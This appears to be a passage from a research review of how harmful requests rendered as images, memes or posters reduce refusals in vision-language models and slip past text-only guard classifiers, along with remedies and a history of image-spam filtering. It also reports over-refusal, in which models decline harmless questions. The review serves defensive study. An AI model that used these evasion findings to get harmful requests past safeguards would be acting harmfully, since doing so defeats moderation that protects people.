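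*Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) presents MemeSafetyBench, a benchmark that attaches a meme to a typed instruction. It has 46,599 harmful pairs and 3,831 harmless ones. All 14 open models in the study refused fewer harmful instructions with the meme than without it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate, for example, fell from 75% to 39%.

The instruction is typed, so the model can read the request even if the meme's caption is illegible. In the tests of rendered text, by contrast, illegible text could hide the request.

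The researchers also compared memes with other images on 514 instructions. One set of images showed harmful text, another showed pictures from an image generator, and a third combined the two. In a second version of the test, the model had to describe the image before it received the instruction. The table shows averages for five models.

| Attached image | Refusals | Harmful answers | Refusals after a description | Harmful answers after a description |
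|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 31.6% | – | – |
| Rendered text | 39.7% | 48.3% | 41.3% | 45.3% |
| Generated picture | 33.2% | 51.2% | 43.6% | 39.8% |
| Generated picture with text | 31.3% | 54.2% | 39.0% | 46.5% |
| Meme | 26.3% | 59.0% | 37.3% | 47.0% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that memes get past safeguards more effectively than rendered text or generated pictures. However, a language model wrote each instruction to fit its meme, while the researchers picked the other images at random from a matching category in an older benchmark. The memes were therefore more relevant to the instructions, which could explain some or all of their greater effect.

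In the single-step test, memes led to 10.7 points more harmful answers than rendered text. Describing the image first reduced that gap to 1.7 points, but it hardly changed the gap between memes and generated pictures, which went from 7.8 points to 7.2.

The comparison also lacked a blank-image control. Compared with no image, refusals fell by 15 points with rendered text and by 28 points with a meme. Some of that fall may come from attaching any image, since a blank canvas doubled harmful compliance on LLaVA-1.5-7B in Zhang and colleagues' study.

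MemeSafetyBench also measures whether a response completes the task, which helps identify confused answers. With memes, 70% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's responses to harmful instructions were harmful, but only 17% completed the task. The model often produced something harmful other than what the user had asked for. Judged only by its harmful response rate, it would look about as useful to a malicious user as LLaVA-1.6-7B (Mistral), which had a rate of 68% but completed 60% of the tasks.

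The number of panels in a meme may also matter. *MER-Bench* (2026) asks models to change a meme's emotional message, and the average score was 36.7 for memes with one panel and 34.0 for memes with several. The task does not test safety, and the two groups contain different memes, so the gap could come from their subjects.

### Separating layout from content and legibility

When layout, content and legibility change together, a benchmark's harmful compliance rates can show that one set of images is riskier than another, but not why. If a model complies less often with a request on a poster than on a white page, the poster's background may have made the words harder to read, the model may have treated them as an advertisement instead of a request from the user, or the picture may have made the harmful meaning more obvious.

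Adding transcriptions would reveal the reading failures, but the other two explanations need further conditions. A researcher could print the same sentence, at the same size and position, on four backgrounds:

| Background | What the comparison with the row above tests |
|---|---|
| White page | – |
| Random pattern | Whether clutter behind the letters matters |
| Unrelated photograph | Whether a recognizable scene matters |
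| Related photograph | Whether the meaning of the scene matters |

The contrast around the letters should be as similar as possible in the last three rows. Otherwise, the effect of low contrast, such as black letters over a dark photograph, could be mistaken for an effect of meaning.

A researcher could test whether the model treats the words in an image as a request or as part of the scene by keeping the image the same and changing the typed prompt. One prompt would say that the user wrote the text, and another that the text was already in a photo the user found. If compliance differs while transcription stays accurate, then compliance depends on whom the model treats as the speaker.

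*DUAL-Bench* already includes some of these backgrounds, but its only task is to describe the image, so it can't show whether models would follow the text. VISAFE-EVAL, a benchmark with handwritten and poster conditions, belongs with the studies of what happens inside the models.

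## Evidence from inside models: whether rendered words reach the text safeguards

Even if a model can transcribe the words in an image and refuses the request, the words may not have caused the refusal. With an open model, researchers can also record the values the network computes and change some of them to see whether the response changes. These measurements come from the model that answers, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues calculated embedding distance with separate models. The measurements could show whether rendered words trigger the same internal process that makes a model refuse a typed request.

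*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* looks for this process in ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, starting with a behavioral test called VISAFE-EVAL.

### Harmful scenes and harmful sentences

VISAFE-EVAL contains 472 harmful requests. The researchers combined each one with eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful scene, and the request itself in standard print, in handwriting or as a poster. Each condition comes with three kinds of typed question:

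- the harmful request
- an unrelated harmless question
- a neutral question that asks for the steps of the activity in the image

This gives about 11,300 samples per model. GPT-4o labeled each response as refusal or compliance.

The neutral question is the most informative because any harmful meaning must come from the image. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Model | Harmful scene | Harmful request in print |
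|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.7% | 97.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.3% | 72.3% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.4% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 10.4% | 61.7% |

Every model refused the printed requests more often than the scenes, with average refusal rates of 88% and 65%. The researchers conclude that refusal increases with the amount of harmful text a model recovers from the image.

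The scenes in this test are mostly computer-generated. The researchers took 370 of them from an older benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, and generated the other 102 as needed. According to Zou and colleagues, the MM-SafetyBench scenes come from the image generator Stable Diffusion.

The figures for print cover only the standard style. The appendix reports handwriting and posters separately for the harmful and harmless questions, but not for the neutral one. With the harmful question, the three styles differed by at most 4 percentage points in any model, which is unsurprising because the model also received the request as typed text. With the harmless question, style mattered more:

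| Image attached to a harmless question | Refusal rate, average of ten models |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| Blank | 4.6% |
| Random noise | 7.2% |
| Ordinary photograph | 13.9% |
| Harmful scene | 18.0% |
| Harmful request as a poster | 22.3% |
| Harmful request in handwriting | 27.1% |
| Harmful request in standard print | 29.2% |

These refusals are unnecessary because the question is harmless and unrelated to the image. All ten models refused less often with the poster than with standard print. Gemma 4 refused 32.1% of the time with print, 21.6% with handwriting and 13.6% with the poster. Without transcriptions, it is unclear whether the posters were simply harder to read.

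The harmful scenes raised the refusal rate by only 4 points compared with ordinary photographs. When these scenes were paired with a harmless question, most of the refusals may therefore have had little to do with harm.

### Does refusal follow the amount of text a model reads?

The two tables show that the amount of text a model recovers can't be the only cause of refusal. Qwen3.5-9B refused all the printed requests when the images came with the neutral question, but only 10.6% when the same images came with a harmless one. The images were equally legible both times, but the model had to act on the words only to answer the neutral question.

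The comparison between scenes and print is also confounded because a printed request states exactly what the user wants, while a scene often leaves it open. A picture of someone at a computer could illustrate a request about fraud or one about homework. A model might refuse the printed request more often because it is more explicit, not because it consists of words.

There is evidence that explicit wording matters by itself. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B pairs of inputs with the same unsafe image and the same intent. One question in each pair stated the harm openly, and the other used harmless wording. The models' representations of the two inputs were similar in general meaning, but the explicit version was much closer to refusal. Both questions were typed,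 so differences in reading text from an image cannot explain the result.

Xiao and colleagues also examined 200 cases in which Qwen3-VL-8B gave an unsafe answer because the danger depended on the image. In 37% of them, the answer ignored the dangerous detail. In the other 63%, the model responded to the detail but failed to account for what it meant for safety. The first group may include perception failures, although a model can detect an object without mentioning it. The second group resembles the safeguard failures in tests of rendered text.

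The researchers suggest that models give too little attention to harmful content in images. In typed requests that the model refused, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention given to text. In requests with unsafe images that it failed to refuse, harmful visual tokens received 3.0% of the attention given to the image. But an image can have hundreds of tokens, so each one gets a smaller share, and the comparison is between text requests the model refused and image requests it didn't.

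The way VISAFE-EVAL counts refusals could also widen the gap between scenes and printed text. Its judge had only two labels and counted a generic non-answer as a refusal. The neutral question is worded as if the image shows an activity, so the judge might have counted a reply like "this is a page of text" as a refusal. InternVL3.5-8B refused 89.2% of the printed requests with the neutral question, but only 81.8% when the user also typed the harmful request. If refusals simply increased with the amount of harmful text, typing the request as well should not have lowered the refusal rate.

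A better test would print a description of each scene as well as the request. If models refused the printed descriptions about as often as the scenes, explicitness would explain most of the gap. Blurring the printed requests in steps and collecting transcriptions would test the researchers' own explanation, because it would vary how much of the text is readable.

### The units behind refusal

The second part of the study was a search for "safety neurons", individual units in the language model that influence refusal. Each model has about a million candidates. The researchers began with units whose activity differed between harmful typed requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. They then intervened on these units to test whether refusal depended on them. They repeated the search twice, because other units can take over when the most important ones stop working.

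They found between 48 and 130 such units per model, averaging 88, or less than 0.01% of the total. When they repeated the search with harmful images and a neutral question, they found between 0 and 9.

Suppressing the text units lowered refusal of typed harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, though the effect ranged from 8 points in Qwen3.5-9B to 87 in Qwen3-VL-2B. It also lowered refusal of harmful scenes with the neutral question by 20 points, so models seem to use some of the same units to refuse both. Suppressing the image units had little effect on refusal of typed requests, but it raised refusal of the VISAFE-EVAL scenes in some models and lowered it in others.

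The paper does not report this intervention for the most relevant case, a harmful request rendered in an image and paired with a neutral question. Its claim that rendered words activate the text safeguards is plausible but rests on refusal rates. Recording the text units while a model processes rendered harmful requests and their harmless counterparts would give more direct evidence. If the units responded to the harmful requests much as they do to typed ones, the words must have reached at least this part of the safeguards.

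Some of these units may control how a model phrases a refusal more than whether it refuses. On one set of typed requests, suppressing them in Qwen3.5-9B reduced standard refusal phrases by 30.5 points but refusals scored by the judge by only 7.5. In other models, such as Qwen3-VL-2B, the two effects were about equal.

### Five directions or fifty?

The researchers also looked at directions, which are patterns of activity across many units. They conclude that about 5 directions capture text safety, while visual safety needs at least 50. The table shows how much removing directions changed the rate of standard refusal phrases in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percentage points. Removing random directions shows how much any intervention of that size disturbs the model.

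| Directions removed | Text safety | Random, text | Visual safety | Random, visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |

The visual effect grows from 30 to 53 points as more directions are used, but the effect of random directions grows too. Subtracting the random effect leaves 25 points for one direction, 22 for five and 28 for fifty, so in this model a single direction has almost as much effect as fifty. The text effect levels off after five directions, but it is so small that these directions probably miss most of what controls refusal.

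Three Qwen3-VL models also showed a larger visual effect with 50 directions than with 5. In the 2B model, the effect grew from 7 to 42 points. Without random directions for comparison, it's unclear how much of this growth is specific to safety.

The small number of image units is better evidence that visual safety is spread out. But the images in this search were harmful scenes, 86% of them real photographs, so neither result shows how models process a harmful sentence in an image.

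### Images that make a request seem safer or more dangerous

Rendered words could reach the language model and still fail to trigger a refusal if the image makes the request appear less harmful. Zou and colleagues found such a shift in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time on typed requests, but only about 65% of the time on requests that included images. Classifiers trained on typed requests labeled about 70% of the harmful image requests as safe.

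The harmful images included generated scenes, rendered text and combinations of the two. The study reports classifier results for all three types together, but behavioral results for each type separately. In all five models, rendered text raised the rate of harmful answers by 19 to 25 points compared with typed requests, while generated scenes changed it by less than 5 points.

VISAFE-EVAL found the opposite, with models refusing printed requests more often than scenes. Different topics are unlikely to be the main reason, because most of its requests come from MM-SafetyBench, which Zou and colleagues also used. The models in VISAFE-EVAL are newer and may have had more safety training with images. VISAFE-EVAL also kept only requests that at least eight of its ten models refused when typed. Scoring differed too, because Zou and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase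 as harmful, even a confused one.

Clear text may also strengthen whichever response a model already tends to give, since a model must understand a request either to help with it or to refuse it for the right reason. Legible words may mainly produce more harmful answers in a model with weak safeguards and more refusals in one with strong safeguards.

In newer models, images can also push a request toward refusal. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) used typed prompts to find the direction that separates refused requests from accepted ones, then strengthened it while Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL3.5-8B described images. In most layers, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the refusal signal from typed text partly carries over to images.

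However, the model's activity for safe images also leaned toward refusal. At one layer of Gemma 3, the intervention made the model refuse 96.4% of them. Subtracting the average activity for plain colored images separated safe from unsafe images better, which suggests that the presence of an image caused some of this lean. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that attaching a blank image made some models refuse more often.

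The two studies tested different models and measured the shift differently, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Zou and colleagues measured it against the boundary between harmful and harmless typed requests, while D'Incà and colleagues measured how closely the model's internal activity for an image aligned with the direction of refusal.

### Seeing without answering

Gupta and Chakraborty's safety-focused instruction made Qwen3-VL-8B decline 32% of the questions in VQA-v2, a set of everyday questions about photographs.

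To check whether the image still influenced these responses, the researchers damaged it and measured the change in the model's score for the first word of its response. When the model declined, the score still depended on the image. Because that first word was part of the refusal, the test shows that the image affected the decision to decline, but not that the model still had the correct answer.

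A second test comes closer to showing this. The researchers weakened the internal pattern associated with declining and counted the answers Qwen3-VL-8B then gave:

| Questions | Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2 | Correct | 63% | 81% |
| VQA-v2 | Incorrect | 5% | 10% |
| VQA-v2 | Declined | 32% | 9% |
| POPE | Correct | 41% | 68% |
| POPE | Incorrect | 3% | 33% |
| POPE | Declined | 56% | 1% |

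On VQA-v2, most of the additional answers were correct, so the model had often extracted enough from the image to answer. On POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about objects in an image, only about half of the additional answers were correct, no better than guessing. The model's uncertainty may have been justified for many of those questions.

The study used neither harmful requests nor images of text, so it does not show whether rendered words reach the safeguards.

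### Attention heads that read text

Other studies trace how a model reads the words in an image. They focus on attention heads, components that select which earlier tokens to draw information from. In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned long documents into images and asked models to find a number or sentence in them. They looked for heads that focused on the correct characters while the model wrote its answer, and called these OCR heads.

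The researchers then switched off 20 heads at a time in Qwen2-VL-7B. The table shows the model's scores on questions about document images (DocVQA) and typed text (Natural Questions). Retrieval heads are those that copy information from typed text.

| Heads switched off | Document images | Typed text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 58.0 |
| 20 random heads | 75.1 | 57.3 |
| 20 OCR heads | 59.7 | 56.8 |
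| 20 retrieval heads | 67.1 | 36.4 |

Switching off the OCR heads mainly harmed reading from images. Baek and colleagues conclude that these heads are distinct from retrieval heads, partly because the two groups overlapped little. In this model, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both groups was 0.347. But if the groups were the same size, they would share about half their heads at that ratio. Switching off the retrieval heads also lowered the score on document images by 9 points.

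*From Retrieval to Recognition* (Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found more overlap between OCR heads and retrieval heads. It tested models on transcribing whole texts, tables and formulas instead of finding one answer. In Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B, between 13 and 17 of the top 20 OCR heads were also among the top 20 retrieval heads, depending on the task. Switching off the top 20 retrieval heads in Qwen2-VL-2B raised its error rate on text images from 11% to 62%.

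The researchers also compared pairs of images that differed in one character. They took what the shared heads read at that position in one image and inserted it while the model processed the other. This moved the model's prediction toward the inserted character far more than the same change in randomly chosen heads did. The shared heads therefore carry information about which character is in the image.

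Huangfu and colleagues conclude that models largely reuse their mechanism for copying typed text when they read text in images. This overlap makes it more plausible that rendered words could reach the text safeguards. But copying a word is a different task from judging a request, so a model could use the same attention heads to copy typed and rendered words and still refuse only the typed request.

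Rendered words also have to reach the language model early enough to affect whether it refuses. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) compared models' internal activity for photographs with and without their text, then removed the difference at various depths. Removing it harmed the reading of text in everyday scenes most at about the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, but at much earlier layers of Phi-4 and InternVL3.5-4B. In InternVL3.5-4B, the removal also severely harmed spatial reasoning, so the removed activity was not specific to text.

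In Qwen3-VL-8B, the middle layers come just before those where Xiao and colleagues could most easily increase refusal, so words from a photograph could become usable in time to influence the decision. However, the most sensitive depth varied with the material. In Qwen3-VL-4B, it was 50% of the way through the network for everyday scenes, 83% for a general OCR test and 11% for infographics. Words that become usable only near the end might be too late to affect a refusal, but Steinberg and Gal tested only harmless tasks.

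## Guard classifiers, deployed moderation and remedies

Words in an image can trigger a refusal only if they reach the part of the system that decides whether to refuse. This is hard to check inside a model but much easier for a separate filter, because a developer can see what the filter receives. Email providers dealt with the problem of text not reaching their filters in the 2000s, when spammers began putting their messages into pictures.

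### Image spam and the first OCR filters

Spam filters in the mid-2000s searched the subject line and body of an email for words typical of spam. To evade these filters, senders put their message in an attached image and filled the body with unrelated text. In *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006) report that about 4% of the spam in their own mailboxes had images attached from October 2004 to August 2005, compared with 25% from April to August 2006.

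One study added OCR to a spam filter. A commercial program extracted the text from each image, and a classifier trained on typed emails judged that text. The table shows the share of image spam that the classifier missed at two limits on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of legitimate emails wrongly blocked.

| Text given to the classifier | Spam missed, up to 5% false alarms | Spam missed, up to 1% false alarms |
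|---|---|---|
| Subject and body | 7.7% | 36.9% |
| Subject, body and OCR text | 3.8% | 25.3% |
| Subject, body and text copied by people | 4.0% | 24.6% |
| OCR text only | 4.8% | 19.0% |

OCR errors had little effect, since text transcribed by people gave almost the same results. The images were easy to read because senders did not yet distort them. Spam also tends to contain many words that indicate it is spam. If OCR reads each letter correctly with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it gets an eight-letter word right 43% of the time, but the chance of recovering at least one of five such words is 94%. A one-sentence request to a chatbot may contain only one word that indicates harm, so OCR errors are more likely to hide the request from a text check.

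The legitimate emails in this test had no images, so the results do not show how often the filter would have blocked a scanned invoice or a party invitation.

Fumera and colleagues also considered how much computation it would take to run OCR on every image. They suggested using it only when less demanding checks were inconclusive, and storing the extracted text so the filter would not have to process identical images again. They expected senders to start distorting their text in the style of CAPTCHAs.

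By 2007, spammers were distorting text to get past filters, much as website owners had done with CAPTCHAs to keep spam programs out. *The emerging role of visual pattern recognition in spam filtering*, by Roli, Fumera and Pillai, shows a spam image from January 2007 that resembles a CAPTCHA. In July, The Register's *Turing test challenges spam filters* (2007) described distorted text in PDF files that advertised German penny stocks.

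### Obscured text as a warning sign

In *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007) measured how much distorting text in images helped spammers. SpamAssassin is an open-source filter that adds up points from many rules and marks an email as spam if the total exceeds 5. Its OCR plug-in adds 3 points if it finds a listed keyword in an image.

The researchers attached artificial images to 1,779 real spam emails and applied three kinds of distortion at ten strengths, keeping the text readable for people throughout. The plug-in recognized the clean image every time. At the highest strength, it recognized about 66% of the images with one kind of distortion and none with the other two. The complete filter still caught 75% to 90% of the emails in its best configuration, because other rules examined features such as the sender's address.

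The researchers then tested the filter on the images that the spammers had actually sent:

| Best configuration, real image spam | Share of emails |
|---|---|
| Caught without the OCR plug-in | 80.8% |
| Caught with the OCR plug-in | 86.8% |
| Flagged by the plug-in itself | 25.3% |

The plug-in flagged 25.3% of the emails but raised the filter's detection rate by only 6 percentage points, because other rules already caught about three-quarters of the emails it flagged.

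Biggio and colleagues concluded that filters should also look for signs that someone had obscured the text. Such a filter does not need to read the message. Roli and colleagues compare this to spotting an intruder by their suspicious camouflage. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2007), in *Image Spam Filtering by Content Obscuring Detection*, proposed simple image-processing methods for this. *Image Spam Filtering Using Visual Information* (2007) describes two features that such a filter can measure: broken or merged characters, and noise that interferes with characters. Both papers report only preliminary tests.

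This approach works best when honest senders have little reason to obscure their text. It does not help with phishing emails, which have to look clean to pass as messages from banks and other companies.

### Guard classifiers that never receive the image

Many current guard classifiers accept only typed text. The paper *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests two of these, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, along with GuardReasoner-VL, which accepts both text and images.

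The researchers tested each guard on 100 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench. In one condition, the guard received the request as typed text. In the other, it received an image of the same words in plain print, always with the same neutral typed instruction to answer the question shown. The researchers repeated both conditions with two sets of harmless requests, one ordinary and one selected to be easily mistaken for harmful. The table shows how many of 100 requests each guard blocked.

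| Guard | Format | Harmful | Harmless but hard to classify | Ordinary harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Typed | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WildGuard | Typed | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Typed | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Image | 99 | 81 | 11 |

The text-only guards blocked nothing in the image condition because the test system passed them only the typed instruction. They never received the harmful words, so they could not have misread or misclassified them, and a larger font or a sharper image would have made no difference.

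The harmless requests help to confirm this, because a guard that blocks no harmful requests may just be too lenient. These two guards gave the same verdict on all 300 images, so their decisions did not depend on the content. GuardReasoner-VL distinguished harmful from harmless requests about equally well in both formats.

The images contained undamaged print, so the 99 blocks do not show how well GuardReasoner-VL would handle blur, handwriting or very small letters.

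### Which part of the system refused?

A developer who looked only at the overall refusal rate could miss this gap. With InternVL3-8B as the model, the system refused 91 of the 100 harmful requests in images when paired with Llama Guard 3, and all 100 when paired with GuardReasoner-VL. Llama Guard 3 blocked none of the requests, so all 91 refusals came from InternVL3-8B itself.

Zhang and colleagues could separate the two sources because a block always produces the same fixed message and stops the request before it reaches the model. They counted exact copies of that message as blocks and used a language model to identify refusals among the other responses. From these counts they calculated

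guard's share of refusals = blocks by the guard ÷ (blocks by the guard + refusals by the model)

The next table adds Pixtral-12B, a model with weaker safeguards. Each row covers 100 harmful requests.

| Model and guard | Format | Blocks by the guard | Refusals by the model | Harmful answers without the guard | Harmful answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, Llama Guard 3 | Typed | 81 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
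| InternVL3-8B, Llama Guard 3 | Image | 0 | 91 | 8 | 9 |
| InternVL3-8B, GuardReasoner-VL | Image | 99 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Pixtral-12B, Llama Guard 3 | Typed | 81 | 10 | 45 | 9 |
| Pixtral-12B, Llama Guard 3 | Image | 0 | 34 | 60 | 61 |
| Pixtral-12B, GuardReasoner-VL | Image | 98 | 0 | 60 | 2 |

A few responses count as both refusals and harmful answers, because the model declined and then partly helped. A difference of one answer, such as 60 versus 61, probably comes from variation between runs or from the judge.

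Llama Guard 3 cut Pixtral-12B's harmful answers to typed requests from 45 to 9 but had no effect on its harmful answers to requests in images. A developer who tested the guard only with InternVL3-8B and then switched to Pixtral-12B would get a much less safe system with the same guard.

The guard's share has a weakness too, because it measures refusals rather than prevented harm. Llama Guard 3 produced 81 of the 96 refusals (84%) of typed requests to InternVL3-8B. But the model gave 5 harmful answers with or without the guard, so it would have handled nearly all of the blocked requests safely. The OCR plug-in in SpamAssassin had a similar overlap with the filter's other rules. To find out what a guard adds, a researcher has to run the same requests without it.

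The other two figures in the paper's title come from typed requests in disguised wording. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of 100 disguised requests, which gave it a share of 41% to 45%. When the researchers gave it the original, plainly worded requests, which a guard in real use would never receive, it blocked 98 and its share rose to 99%. Tests of OCR-based checks can go wrong in the same way if the researcher gives the text check a perfect transcript instead of the OCR program's output.

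### What deployed systems check

According to its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, OpenAI addressed the gap by using OCR to extract the text from each image and calculating moderation scores for it, in addition to checking typed text. The system card reports a 100% refusal rate for screenshots of harmful text, but this figure covers the whole system, so readers cannot tell how many refusals came from the OCR check and how many from the model.

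OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 (2026) describes a safety model that checks all the text and images a user sends to the image generator. Because it examines both formats, it avoids the gap left by text-only guards. If any of the input breaks the rules, the system does not generate a picture. The model also checks the finished picture before the user sees it, so it can catch a harmful picture even if the first check missed the words that led to it.

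This description explains what the safety model receives, but a developer would also need to know how reliably it reads text. A useful test would give the filter each harmful and harmless request as typed text, in clear print, and in small or blurred print. It would count the filter's blocks separately from the model's refusals. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Making MLLMs Blind*, scored text extraction separately from moderation and found weaknesses in both.

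Developers who assemble their own systems should also check which categories a moderation service applies to images. OpenAI's moderation model gives images a zero in its text-only categories, and developers can learn as little about the content from those zeros as from Llama Guard 3's zero blocks.

### Remedies and the failures they address

A remedy helps only if it matches the cause of the failure. The table lists the main options.

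| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription and a text check | A text-only filter does not receive the words | The filter may misjudge the words it receives |
| Multimodal guard | The filter does not receive the words, or the model answers requests it should refuse | The guard may be unable to read the words |
| Safety training on varied renderings | The model reads a harmful request and helps | The model may be unable to read other requests |
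| Higher resolution | The text is too small for the model or filter to read | The model may still help with a request it reads |
| Flagging unreadable text | The filter cannot read the words | Clear harmful text passes this check |
| Suppressing text in the vision encoder | Misleading words make the model misidentify an object | The model's safeguards stay the same |

### Transcription and a text check

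The simplest repair for a text-only guard is to give it a transcript of the image. Its success depends on two probabilities:

share of requests blocked = share transcribed × share of transcribed requests that the guard flags

Suppose a VLM can read 90 of 100 harmful requests in images, while a separate OCR program, which supplies the guard's text, can read 70 of those 90. If the guard flags 81% of the requests it receives, as Llama Guard 3 did with typed requests, it blocks 57. The VLM can still read the other 33, because the OCR program missed 20 and the guard classified 13 as safe.

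The developer could replace the OCR program with the VLM's own transcription, so that the guard receives all 90 requests. The guard would then block 73 and miss 17, which is still 19% of the requests it receives. Better transcription removes the first kind of error, but the developer needs a better guard to reduce that 19%.

Using the VLM's own transcription lets the guard check the same words the model will act on. However, some models refuse to transcribe, correct words they should copy, or follow instructions in the text instead of copying them. The system therefore needs a rule for handling failed transcriptions. Treating an empty transcript as safe would let through the images the filter has the least information about.

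An extra reading step also adds delay and expense. The two-pass tests showed that it can lower the quality of ordinary answers if the model works only from the transcript. A developer can avoid the drop in quality by using the transcript for the safety check and still giving the model the original image.

ECSO, an existing defense, puts the check after the answer. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the request as usual.
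2. The model judges whether its answer is harmful.
3. If so, it describes the image in words.
4. It answers again, using the description instead of the image.

A request takes two model calls if the first answer seems safe and four if it does not. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, the total price per request was typically 1.1 to 2.3 times the price without a defense.

ECSO had little effect in that study when it worked from the disguised typed requests. Across four combinations of model and disguise, the harmful compliance rate changed by between −7 and +4 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. With access to the original requests, ECSO appeared to lower the rate by 8 to 38 points. The attached image in these tests was unrelated to the request, so the results do not show how well ECSO handles harmful words in an image.

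### Multimodal guards

A multimodal guard reads the image directly, so it needs no transcript. GuardReasoner-VL cut Pixtral-12B's harmful answers to requests in images from 60 to 2, while the two text-only guards left them at 59 and 61. It also blocked 11 of 100 ordinary harmless requests in images.

This false-positive rate has a large effect because most requests are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, the guard blocks 99 of the harmful ones and about 1,090 harmless ones, or 11 false alarms for each correct block. Llama Guard 3, given a perfect transcript, would block only 81 of the harmful requests but also only about 100 harmless ones.

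These estimates are rough. Llama Guard 3 blocked one of the 100 ordinary harmless requests, but with so small a sample, its true rate of false alarms could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5.4%, or about 20 to 540 in the example. Real transcripts also contain errors, which would probably make it block fewer harmful requests.

GuardReasoner-VL blocked about as many ordinary requests when they were typed (14 of 100) as when they were shown as images, so most of its false alarms come from a strict standard rather than trouble with images. A developer could try relaxing that standard, but the guard might then miss more harmful requests.

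Newer multimodal guards score higher on general tests. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained guards for text, images, video and audio on 181,000 samples. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the guard flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Guard | Average F1, prompts with images | Average F1, answers to prompts with images |
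|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 92.4 | 70.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 76.1 | 63.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 38.8 | 42.7 |

GuardReasoner-Omni has a clear lead on prompts, where it beats GuardReasoner-VL by 16 points, compared with 7 on answers. Part of its lead on prompts may come from overlap between training and test sources, because four of the five image benchmarks for prompts also supplied training data for the guard.

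The averages also mix several kinds of image, including photographs without any words. GuardReasoner-VL scored only 76.1 here but blocked 99 of 100 harmful requests in clear print. A developer mainly concerned about rendered text should therefore test for it directly.

These guards write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, which takes time. Zhu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner-Omni to reason more briefly by penalizing long reasoning only when the guard had judged both the prompt and the answer correctly. The penalty therefore did not discourage longer reasoning on cases the guard still got wrong.

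*OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents another guard, which returns a verdict, the rules that the input breaks and a written explanation. An explanation that quotes the text in the image would help a reviewer see whether the guard had read it. The explanation would be weaker evidence of why the guard reached its verdict, because a model's stated reason may not be the real one.

### Safety training and higher resolution

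A filter in front of the model does not change the model's own safeguards. If a model refuses a harmful request in typed form but helps when it reads the same request in an image, developers can train it to respond to both in the same way.

The closest tested example is *Reading, Not Thinking*, which used self-distillation to train a model to answer images of math problems with the solutions it had given to the typed versions. For safety training, a developer could collect the model's proper refusals of typed requests and pair them with images of those requests in many fonts, sizes and levels of blur. The success with math makes this plausible but does not show that refusals would carry over to new renderings. To test that, the developer would have to keep some fonts and kinds of image damage out of training.

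The training set should also include harmless requests with the same fonts and damage, paired with helpful answers. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse whenever text looks unusual, which may be why GPT-4.1 refused more often when backgrounds were noisy. Strengthening a model's internal refusal signal carries a similar risk, since it led Gemma 3 to refuse safe images.

Processing images at a higher resolution can prevent the system from shrinking a legible page until the text is too small to read, but it cannot restore letters that were already blurred in the original.

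Raising the image resolution can make a model more or less safe, depending on how well it already reads the text. If a model mostly fails to read small text, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably did at 6 pixels, a higher resolution could increase harmful answers. In Song and colleagues' tests, however, Qwen3-VL could already read most of the low-resolution text, and it complied less often at high resolution. Developers should therefore measure refusals again after raising the resolution.

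The guard should receive at least as much image detail as the model. If the guard receives a downscaled copy while the model receives the full-size image, the model may be able to read small print that the guard cannot.

Higher resolution also takes more compute. In Qwen3-VL-8B, tripling an image's width and height multiplies the number of visual tokens by nine, and the model has to process all of them even if most of the page is blank.

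### Flagging unreadable text

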